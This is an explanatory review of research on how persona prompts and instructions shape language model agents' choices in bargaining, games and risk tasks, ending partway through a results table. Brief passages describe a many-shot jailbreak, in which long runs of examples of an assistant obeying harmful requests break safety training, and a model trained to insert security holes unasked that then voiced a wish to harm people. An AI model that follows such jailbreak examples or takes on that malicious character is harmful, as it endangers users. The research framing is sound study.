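# How persona prompts and human-written instructions shape the beliefs and strategies of language model agents

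## How a prompt reaches an agent's choices

A language model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as what price to bid, which move to make in a game, what message to send, or which software tool to call. The model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. People wrote almost all the text such an agent works from, including the books, web forums and code its developer trained the model on, the description of the character it plays, and the instructions for its task. Any of these texts can carry beliefs about the world, an attitude to risk, or assumptions about how other players will behave. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may never have intended to pass these on.

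### From text predictor to agent

Developers start with pre-training, in which they adjust the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until it predicts well how the texts in a very large collection continue. The result is a base model. Predicting text about people requires some model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them wants and knows.

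A base model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer feeds it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts its parameters towards the replies the developer prefers, which gives the model a default character. This character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, depends on the dialogue format. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model didn't write a poem but continued the line as if it were a field in a programmer's notebook file.

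The prompt is the text the model receives before it acts. Suppose Dana wants an agent to sell her used bicycle. Her prompt might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Persona prompt | You are a patient, careful negotiator who dislikes risk. |
| Instruction: goal | Sell Dana's bicycle for as much as you can. |
| Instruction: limit | Do not accept less than $150. |
| Instruction: manner | Stay polite, and do not reveal the limit. |
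| Situation | The buyer has offered $140 and wants an answer today. |

Everything except the situation normally goes in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation and tells the model who it is and what to do. A persona prompt assigns an identity, a role or a personality. An instruction states a goal, a rule, a limit or a manner of acting. Both terms refer to what the text does, so they still apply when it appears outside the system prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B has no system slot, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) put its personas at the top of the user's message and still called them persona prompts.

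Dana's prompt doesn't cover most of what could happen. The buyer might offer $145 and a good lock, or ask to pay next month. A prompt is like an incomplete contract in this respect, and something other than Dana's words has to fill the gaps.

A persona can fill gaps that instructions leave. An instruction such as the $150 limit specifies the required behaviour, whereas "patient, careful negotiator" describes a kind of person, and the model has to draw on what it has learned about how such people behave. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave GPT-4 personas ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", then asked how fair it was for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. GPT-4 judged the increases unfair or very unfair under the left-wing personas and was more tolerant under the conservative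 and libertarian ones. Under nearly all the personas, it judged larger increases more harshly. Nothing in the prompt linked politics to shovel prices, so the link must have come from training. It might even have come from the original 1986 study of the shovel question, which the model could have memorised. Horton and colleagues therefore repeated the question in ten other languages and with other goods and occasions, and found that the pattern held. However, the agent was only giving opinions about a shopkeeper and had nothing at stake.

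An agent's behaviour has three possible sources: habits acquired from training text and post-training, the persona, and the instructions. A single run cannot separate their effects. If Dana's agent settles at $170, halfway between the buyer's $140 and an asking price of $200, the cause could be that hagglers in the training text tend to meet in the middle, or it could be the word "patient" or the word "polite" in the prompt. Researchers can find out by ablation, which means removing one part of the prompt, leaving the rest unchanged, and running the agent many times to see which effect disappears.

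### The selection account

One popular account of how a persona line works treats the model as able to imitate many kinds of writer or character, and treats the prompt as evidence about which kind is now speaking. Write k for a type of character. Then

p(action | prompt) = Σₖ p(action | k) · p(k | prompt)

The probability that an agent chooses an action is a weighted average of the probabilities that each type would choose it. Each type's weight is its probability given the prompt, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to its probability before the prompt times the probability of seeing this prompt with that type.

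In an invented example, there are two types, cautious and bold, with starting shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious type gambles 20% of the time and the bold type 70%, so before any evidence the agent gambles with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. The prompt then includes the phrase "protect my savings", which has probability 0.30 under the cautious type and 0.10 under the bold one. Multiplying each type's share by the probability of the phrase gives 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The cautious share rises to 0.18 / 0.22, or about 0.82, and the probability of gambling falls to 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.7, or about 0.29. The phrase gives no instruction about gambling and affects the agent's choice only through what it suggests about the speaker.

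The effect of a phrase depends heavily on the starting shares. If post-training had already pushed the cautious share to 0.95, the same phrase would lower gambling only from 22.5% to about 21%. Cautious wording also can't push gambling below 20% in this example, because the cautious type itself gambles 20% of the time. An order like "never gamble" can, so instructions must also affect choices in another way. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula in which the context appears in both factors, shifting both the weights on the speakers and what each speaker does. A cautious character who is ordered not to gamble then stops gambling but remains the same character.

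*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed describing a chatbot's behaviour as role-play, so that people could use everyday psychological words without ascribing to the model human characteristics it lacks. The paper compares this to the game of 20 questions. Whereas a person picks an object and sticks to it, a chatbot never commits to one, and each answer only narrows the set of objects consistent with its answers so far. Shanahan and colleagues think the same holds for the characters a chatbot plays, though they do not mean to imply that the characters are explicitly represented inside it.

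*The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, extends the idea to training. In its formal statement, pre-training gives the model a distribution over personas, post-training updates that distribution as if each training dialogue were evidence about the Assistant, and the conversation then conditions it further. One known way to break safety training is to give the model a long run of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. On this view, those examples would be overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

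### How well the account holds up

It is a model of the process. Nobody has established it as the mechanism.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a quantitative test. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a psychopath, then asked it whether various statements were things it would say. If each answer counts as evidence, Bayes' rule implies that the log odds on the persona should equal b + γN^(1−α), where b is the starting log odds, N the number of examples, γ the weight of the evidence and α a discount on later examples. Plotted as a probability, this is an S-shaped curve that changes little at first, then rises suddenly and levels off. The model's answers followed the curve closely,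 with an average correlation of 0.98 between predictions and held-out data. The researchers used two other models of similar size as a check.

The fit is good, but the experimenters estimated b from the behaviour itself because they had no separate way to observe it. The underlying reason, according to *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), is that a pretrained model has no known prior over personas, so there is no correct posterior to compare it with. Dozens of sample answers are also a different sort of evidence from the single descriptive sentence in most persona prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues tested only contrasts between a persona and its absence.

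Marks and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, from training. Researchers who trained a model to insert security holes into code unasked found that it began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, although the code was the same. The difference makes sense if training makes the model more like the sort of character who would write the training responses, because inserting a security hole suggests malice unless someone asked for it, in which case it suggests a willingness to oblige.

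In the discussion under *The Persona Selection Model*, a commenter objected that the theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after the training would also have counted as a success. The commenter argued that predictions made in advance would be worth much more. One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness, and that what matters is whether malicious behaviour rises compared with the same model before training, which takes the base rate out of the comparison. The commenter conceded that another case was harder to explain away, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to claim that the United States has 38 states. The general objection still has force, because an account with freely adjustable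 starting shares can be fitted to many results after the fact.

A more pressing doubt for agents is that the selection account fits base models most naturally, while nearly all deployed agents are post-trained. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes a model's personality largely independent of context, so the model can no longer flexibly take on whatever character the text suggests. They compared seven open base models with their post-trained versions on real human dialogue. Human replies were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own output, but much less predictable than their own output to the post-trained models. This result concerns wording and may not hold for choices. If the argument carries over, though, commercial assistants resemble the 0.95 case above, and a persona line will move them less than the formula's proponents expect. Marks and colleagues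 agree that post-training narrows the range of characters but hold that context can still shift the distribution that remains, so the two groups disagree about the degree of the effect.

Marks and colleagues also found a result in their own experiments that plain selection does not explain. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability exercise and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's text with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of this prompt, its base model chose the two outcomes about equally often. Pure text prediction gives no reason for the coin to favor one side, especially in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues conclude that the view of training as mere conditioning is somewhat too strong, and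 they are unsure how complete their account is.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the picture of the model as an actor. In an exchange that *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes, he argues that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the Anthropic essay, replied by asking what the model is doing when it fills in John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. The disagreement could matter for Dana. Her careful negotiator can replace the Assistant if the Assistant is one role among many. But if the Assistant is something more settled, her prompt only adds the negotiator on top of it, and the default may resurface when the agent has to make a choice.

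### Traits come in bundles

Whatever the mechanism, a persona line brings in traits it doesn't mention. Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits a vast number of different people. Two runs of the same persona can therefore differ in anything the list doesn't specify, even if the model makes no error.

Traits the prompt doesn't mention also follow a pattern. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed only a simulated user's attitude to risk and then had the model make unrelated choices, such as between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one. These choices shifted with the risk persona in all thirteen models they tested. The selection account readily explains this, since bold people and bright colours go together in human writing. More surprisingly, when the prompt added that the user had no colour preference,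 between 37.7% and 76.3% of 477 test cases in five open models still shifted by more than 15 percentage points. Stating a definite colour preference cut that share to at most 3.6%.

In a further test, blocking the models' internal connection back to the persona text as they weighed the options removed 72% to 88% of the unwanted shift. So the models were mostly drawing on the persona text again at each choice, which fits poorly with the idea that the prompt selects a character once and the character then acts on its own. The formula can still hold, because it describes probabilities and not the mechanism that produces them. In experiments, changing "cautious" to "bold" in a prompt may change several things at once, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference to risk attitude.

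### Payoffs and strategies

To see whether a persona changed what an agent does, researchers need situations in which the choices have known consequences. Game theory supplies them. A payoff is a number that says how good an outcome is for a player. A strategy is a rule that says what a player does in each situation it may meet. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect (the first number is the payoff of the player in the rows):

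| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating yields 3 and 0. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other player does. In this game it always does strictly better. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing alone, because a player who switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation gives both players more, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 by defecting.

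An agent's choice in the dilemma is little evidence of what it believes. If the agent assigns probability q to the other player cooperating, its expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) from defecting. The second is larger for every q from 0 to 1, so an agent that cares only about these payoffs should defect whether or not it trusts the other player. An agent that cooperates in a single round either cares about something else or has made a mistake.

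If the 5 is lowered to a 2, cooperating becomes the better reply to a cooperator, while defecting remains the better reply to a defector. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3q exceeds 2q + (1 − q), which happens when q, the probability that the other player cooperates, is above one half. In this version, the choice reveals what the agent believes about the other player, provided the agent is trying to maximize its own payoff. A persona that lowers cooperation in the altered game but not in the original has probably changed what the agent expects of others. If it lowers cooperation in both, it has more likely changed what the agent values.

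When the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, a strategy can depend on earlier moves, for example by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Defecting in every round is then no longer a dominant strategy.

### Measuring attitude to risk

Researchers usually measure risk attitude with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values as much as a given gamble. For example, the gamble might be a fair coin toss for $0 or $10, which pays $5 on average. A standard formula for the utility of an amount x is x^(1−g)/(1−g), where a higher g means more dislike of risk.

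With g = 0, utility is the amount itself and the certainty equivalent is $5. With g = 0.5, utility is 2√x. The $10 prize has a utility of about 6.32 and the zero prize has a utility of 0, so the toss has an expected utility of about 3.16. Solving 2√c = 3.16 gives a certainty equivalent of $2.50. This agent would give up half of the toss's average value to avoid the uncertainty. An agent with a negative g prefers risk, and at g = −1 the certainty equivalent is about $7.07.

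An agent that prices the toss at $2.50 may dislike risk, or it may have handled the calculation badly. The economist Ryan Oprea found that people show the classic pattern of risk attitudes even in tasks that involve no risk, which he attributes to their falling back on rules of thumb when a valuation is complex. Horton and colleagues had five models supply certainty equivalents in a version of his experiments, and the answers gave suggestive support to his explanation. Giving an agent a task with the same arithmetic but no element of chance helps to tell whether its price reflects risk aversion or poor calculation.

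### Choices against stated reasons

An agent's explanations don't always match its strategy. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, models correctly reported that their simulated user had no colour preference while their choices kept shifting. When the same team attached incidental colour labels to the brochures of two investment funds, the measured effect of the risk persona shifted by 25.5 percentage points, although the returns stayed the same. Asking the model whether it had understood the persona would not have revealed these shifts. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) altered a small model's internal state without changing its prompt. The model's answers to a partner who had betrayed it then sounded more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving.

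Testing whether a persona changes an agent's choices or only its stated reasons requires recording its actions separately from its text, over many runs, in situations where different strategies would lead to different actions. For Dana's agent, this means recording the offers it accepts, the rounds it waits and the deals it walks away from. If a patient version and an impatient version write very different messages but close at the same prices, after the same number of rounds, with the same buyers, the persona has changed how the agent talks but not its bargaining strategy.

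## What models do with no persona: habits learned from human text

Measuring a persona's effect on an agent requires knowing how the agent would act without it. Dana's bicycle agent would still bargain in some way if she deleted the line about patience and risk, and the line's effect is how much it changes that default.

Horton and colleagues argue that a language model with no persona should still behave a good deal like a person. Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who pursues a stated objective without error. Horton and colleagues propose *Homo silicus* as a counterpart, a language model that researchers can endow with money, information and preferences and then observe. They call language models "implicit computational models of humans" because developers train them to respond to requests much as a person would, and because the training text is full of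 information about how people behave. That information comes from published social science and from ordinary writing in which people decide what to buy, complain about prices or work out how to ask for a raise.

An economist might object that this text records what people say, and people misstate their intentions when money is involved. Horton and colleagues reply that in much of the text, people explain what they really want and how they plan to get it. Models can now learn one such tactic from the paper itself, which is public. One author's father, who runs a construction company, claims that he negotiates well partly because he can read upside down, and people tend to write their true limit on the paper in front of them.

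### Two human experiments, rerun on models

In 2002 the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published a set of sharing games. In each game, one player chooses between two fixed divisions of money, and the other has no say. For example, the chooser might keep 600 and leave the other player 400, or keep 300 and leave 700. Horton and colleagues described six of these games to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek. They asked each model for its preferred division 100 times per game, without assigning it a persona.

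People disagreed with one another in most of these games. In one, 52% chose an equal split of 400 each over a division with a larger total. By contrast, Llama-3-70B tended to take the larger payoff for itself, while the other three models tended to choose whichever division had the larger total. Each model was fairly consistent across games, so it resembled one type of person more than a population.

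Horton and colleagues got closer to the human results by mixing personas. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% agents told to care only about their own payoff, 37% told to care only about the total payoff and 10% told to care only about fairness. They chose the mixtures using the six simple games, then tested them on more complicated two-stage games. Across the models, the mixtures had a mean squared error of 0.094 against human choices, compared with 0.182 for models without a persona.

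The same thing happened in the rerun of Oprea's experiment. Oprea showed people 100 closed boxes, some holding $25 and the rest empty, and elicited their certainty equivalents, the sure payments they valued as much as the payout from the boxes. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one random box. In the mirror version, they received the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk. With ten full boxes, the lottery pays $2.50 on average and the mirror pays exactly $2.50. In both versions, people overpriced small chances of a gain and underpriced large ones, and they did the reverse for losses.

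The models faced the same choice with $50 boxes and 19 probabilities between 5% and 95%. The weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Haiku 3, clearly deviated from the expected value in the way people do. With no persona, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek mostly gave the expected value, which is the correct answer for the mirror and a risk-neutral answer for the lottery. These stronger models showed the human pattern most clearly when the prompt said "you are very bad at math", so they had evidently learned how people misprice gambles.

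Some human biases persist in stronger models. In a budget exercise that Horton and colleagues adapted from a 1988 study, presenting one allocation as the current budget multiplied GPT-4's odds of choosing it by about 2.5 and GPT-4o's by about 1.4. The researchers gave the agents views on road safety, so this was not purely default behavior. But they also rotated which allocation was presented as current, so those views can't explain the preference for the current budget.

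### Default attitudes to risk

An agent that takes a gamble may like risk, or it may have failed to notice the danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate the two. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through hidden wind, deciding how urgently emergency patients need care, and dividing a portfolio between safer and more volatile assets. In each task the agent rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted its action into one of five categories from most cautious to boldest. They then fitted a curve E(x), the expected category when the agent's danger rating, divided by 100, is x. The agent's risk attitude is the area under that curve,

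A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

which runs from 1 for the most cautious possible agent to 5 for the boldest. Two agents that report the same danger but act differently get different scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked in the same order, from cautious to bold, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the patient and portfolio tasks. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results is not ideal, but three random rankings would put five given models in the same order only about once in 14,400 tries, so the exclusion can't explain the agreement. The order of the models differed between tasks when they were ranked by how sharply their actions changed as their danger ratings rose.

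All six models also scored within a narrow part of the human range. Six scores usually span a smaller range than a hundred scores do, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute the models' narrow range to post-training, but they tested no base models.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares survey respondents in four cities with GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on ordinary lottery questions. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, city, education and income and asked the model to answer as that person would, so the answers reflect the attitude a model attributes to an ordinary resident. The table gives each estimate as g, the measure of risk aversion from the previous section.

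| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

Three of the Sydney questions illustrate the size of these gaps. Each offered a choice between a coin toss paying $0.50 or $20 and a sure amount, which was $8, $6 or $4. For a person with the average human risk aversion of 0.420, the toss is worth about $7.33, so they would take the sure $8 but choose the toss over $6 or $4. At o1-mini's 0.641 the toss is worth about $5.60. At GPT-4o's 1.387 it is worth only about $1.72, so GPT-4o would refuse it every time. The models were more risk-averse than people in all of the eight comparisons except o1-mini in Hong Kong.

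GPT-4o also priced gambles close to their expected value for Horton and colleagues, who used a different prompt. Song and colleagues' prompt described a person, asked for a choice instead of a price, and told the model to weigh expected income against potential risks. Switching the prompt to Chinese also raised GPT-4o's estimate for Nanjing from 0.357 to 0.951. Because the results depend so much on the prompt, a single number can't adequately describe GPT-4o's attitude to risk.

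In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on Llama-3.3-70B, leaving the persona slot of the prompt empty. An agent forages at one of nine locations. Location x pays x² points, so the rewards run from 1 to 81, but a predator attacks more often at the locations that pay more, and each attack takes away 10 points. The agent has to learn the chance of attack from experience over 120 rounds. Okada and colleagues compared 100 agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

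They estimated an exponent θ for each player, such that a payoff of x counts as x^θ. A θ of 1 is risk-neutral, and anything lower is risk-averse (for gains, θ is 1 − g). The agents averaged 0.65 and the people 0.74. This difference is modest. Location 9 pays 3.24 times as much as location 5, which counts as about 2.4 times as much for the average person and 2.1 times for the average agent. The agents' extra caution did not lower their scores. In the second half of the solo rounds, they earned 11.6 points a round and the people earned 11.4. The predator caught the agents in 24% of those rounds and the people in 33%.

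The spread differed more than the average did. The standard deviation of θ was 0.19 among the agents and 0.33 among the people. All 100 agents were the same model with the same prompt, so they could differ only through chance in their sampled answers and in the attacks they met, whereas people also differ in temperament. Horton and colleagues argue that a model reproduces the variety in its training text rather than averaging it. In their example, a model that had read millions of reports of random numbers between 0 and 1 would produce numbers across the whole range instead of answering 0.5 every time. With this model and this game, however, the agents varied noticeably less than the people did.

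The compression is the model's default, and personas can change it. When Okada and colleagues added risk-averse, neutral and risk-seeking personas, θ ranged from 0.33 to 1.40. They then paired these persona agents, and each pair foraged at the midpoint of its two choices. Partners moved towards each other overall, as human partners do, but by a different process. After a successful round, people moved about 0.37 of a step closer for each step of distance from their partner, while agents moved about 0.08. The agents also showed no detectable response to their partner's latest move.

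### Contributions that ignore the stakes

In the foraging game, the agents chose safer locations against the more dangerous predator. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that agents responded much less to changes in risk in a group game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

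If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). If everyone contributes a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. A risk-neutral group therefore does better by contributing only when p is above one half. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so players lose whatever they contribute and help no one.

Six copies of the same model, with no persona, played ten games at each of eleven risk levels (p). Of the five models, Grok 4.20 contributed by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each contributed close to 20 units at every risk level above zero. When p was 0, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed about as much. People who played the original version of this experiment were much more sensitive to the risk. Half of the groups succeeded when p was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1.

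The prompt might have encouraged this. It called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target, included two hints at an equal split and did not state what the players were trying to achieve. Huynh and colleagues therefore tried a neutral wording, then added an opening to it which said that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table gives the average contribution out of 40.

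| Risk and prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, original | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| p = 0, neutral | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| p = 0, neutral with goal | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| p = 0.1, neutral with goal | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| p = 0.9, neutral with goal | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

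Removing the moral language had little effect, but stating the goal nearly eliminated pointless contributions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and cut Qwen3-235B's by about three quarters. Stating the goal did not make most models weigh the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at 10% risk to the fair share at 90%. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the goal and did not test one that asked for the best result for the group, so they can't tell whether the models responded to having any goal or to being told to be selfish.

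Strong risk aversion could explain some of the flat pattern. At p = 0.1, each agent gets a sure 20 if everyone contributes and a 90% chance of 40 if nobody does. An agent whose risk aversion g is above about 0.85 prefers the sure 20. But neither attitudes to risk nor kindness can explain contributing at p = 0, where there is no risk and the money helps nobody.

Ignorance of the payoffs doesn't explain this behavior well either. In separate questions that had no effect on the game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan had the higher average payoff, and they changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. However, the questions didn't cover p = 0, and a very risk-averse agent could answer them correctly and still contribute.

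The models reacted to other players. When one model played with five scripted partners who always gave the same amount, the amount the partners gave explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four of the models' contributions, and risk explained at most 5%. For an agent that always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half of the variation. With partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B contributed about 12 units and Grok 4.20 about 11 after the target had become unreachable. The prompt showed every past contribution but not the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain part of this waste.

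### Text, memory or post-training

Any resemblance between these defaults and human behaviour has three competing explanations. Models may have learned general patterns from human writing, memorised the published experiments, or learned in post-training to behave in ways that people approve of.

Simple recall is a poor explanation for the models' behavior. As Horton and colleagues point out, the results of the sharing games are almost certainly in the training data, and a model repeating them would have divided the money as people did. In the snow-shovel study, the researchers also had GPT-4 write ten scenarios designed to reverse the link between politics and views on price rises, but none reversed it. The foraging game is an even better test because the human results appeared in 2026, well after Meta released Llama-3.3-70B. The model is very unlikely to have seen them, yet its average risk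 attitude came close to the human one.

Models may instead remember a general idea, such as the principle that everyone should pay an equal share, and this is harder to rule out. The neutral prompt of Huynh and colleagues no longer named the game, but it kept rules and numbers that a model could recognise from a well-known experiment. Even a model that had never read about the experiment could divide 120 by six players and ten rounds to get an equal share of 2 per round.

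In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied post-training by comparing 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model the history of a game up to the point of decision, recorded the probabilities it assigned to words such as "accept" and "reject", and measured how well these correlated with what the person did.

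The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Memorization of the experiments is unlikely to explain this, because the two models in a pair share most of their pre-training, so it should help both. Post-training seems to have removed some of what the base models had learned about how people bluff, retaliate and return favours.

Single decisions gave the opposite result. Shapira and colleagues used 2,416 computer-generated one-round matrix games, so the exact games would not be in textbooks, although their twelve underlying types are familiar. The post-trained models won about four comparisons for every one they lost. They also won about two to one on lottery choices and did better in the opening round of the longer games. Their predictions for the one-round games were closer to Nash equilibrium, which correlates at 0.62 with what people chose. This suggests that post-training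 pulls a model towards how a sensible player ought to act, which improves its predictions when people act sensibly but worsens them once players have built up a history of favours and grudges.

Shapira and colleagues also gave both models in each pair a persona, such as a selfish or an emotional player. In bargaining and negotiation, the base model still won at least 94% of the comparisons under each persona, so the personas did not undo what post-training had changed. However, these figures show how often the base model won, not by how much. They also measure how well a model predicts other people's moves, and a model could predict human retaliation perfectly even if it never retaliated itself.

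The dispute over Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, involves the same gap between predicting and acting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised models of each task. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, replies that this leads to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether the results reflect anything beyond learning one dataset. The criticism most relevant to agents comes from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which let Centaur make the choices itself and found that its behaviour diverged systematically from human data, despite its accurate predictions.

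Other critics had reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left only a participant's past choices. This suggested that it might be relying on simple habits, such as people's tendency to repeat their last answer. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. They hid what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, but kept their past choices. This removed 75.7% of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance, so the models could not predict well from past choices alone.

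All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models beat an untrained 14-billion-parameter base model at predicting the behavior of new participants in familiar kinds of experiments, but only three beat it on eighteen new experiments. Even after direct training on millions of human choices, the models' likeness to people was mostly limited to the tasks they were trained on. Oh and Gobet started from base models, and they cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that post-training makes models less like people across model families and sizes.

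The likeness therefore seems to come mainly from general regularities in human writing, and post-training seems to narrow it and shift it towards approved behaviour. The evidence is strongest for predictions. For agents that choose their own moves, the studies above don't compare a similar set of base models with their post-trained versions. Huynh and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models to pay their share, but they call this an untested hypothesis.

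### Why watching the default is not enough

An agent with no persona is still influenced by the assistant character from post-training and by the wording of the task. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen3-235B's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Anyone who had run only the first prompt might have concluded that the model contributes slightly less than its share. Outside researchers also cannot trace such a habit to post-training in the leading commercial models, because the developers do not release the base versions.

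An agent's default behavior is also little help in predicting how it will respond to a persona. In the earlier example with a cautious and a bold type, the phrase "protect my savings" lowered an agent's gambling from 40% to about 29%. A second agent, with a single settled character, might also gamble 40% of the time by default, but it would stay at 40% with the phrase added, because the phrase adds no information about who is speaking. On one-off choices, no number of runs without the phrase would distinguish the two agents, but running both again with it would.

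## Experiments that assign a persona in a game

Several groups have given agents a persona in a game with known payoffs and recorded whether their moves changed. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, varied both the persona and the visibility of the payoffs, which lets us test whether an agent with a persona still responds to incentives.

### Personas against payoffs

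In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game, four copies of one model play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. The industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, the government can regulate or not, the activist can campaign or wait, and the citizen can buy cheap goods or pay more for green ones. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes. The paper focuses on the two extremes: the Green Transition, in which all four choose the environmental action, and the Tragedy of the Commons, in which none does.

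Each of the 53 scenarios has a short story and a payoff table. In 41 of them, the Green Transition is a Nash equilibrium and the Tragedy is not. In one of these, a global carbon tax of $200 a ton wipes out the profits from polluting. In the other 12, the reverse is true. For example, a trade embargo cuts off the imported parts that clean factories need. In another of the 12, a debt crisis, the industrialist's payoff is between 9.5 and 15 for polluting and between −0.5 and 3 for producing cleanly. Polluting is a dominant strategy there, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma, so no belief about the other players could justify clean production.

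In half the runs, each agent received a short persona. The industrialist's persona read, "You prefer profitability and flexibility, but repeated scandals could invite harsh regulation." In the other half, the agents were only numbered players in a strategic game. Within each half, some agents saw the full payoff table and others had only the story. Each of the four small, open models played every scenario five times per condition. The results table gives the percentage of games that ended in any Nash equilibrium.

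| Scenarios and model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, Qwen-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Green, Qwen-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Green, Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Green, Llama-8B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
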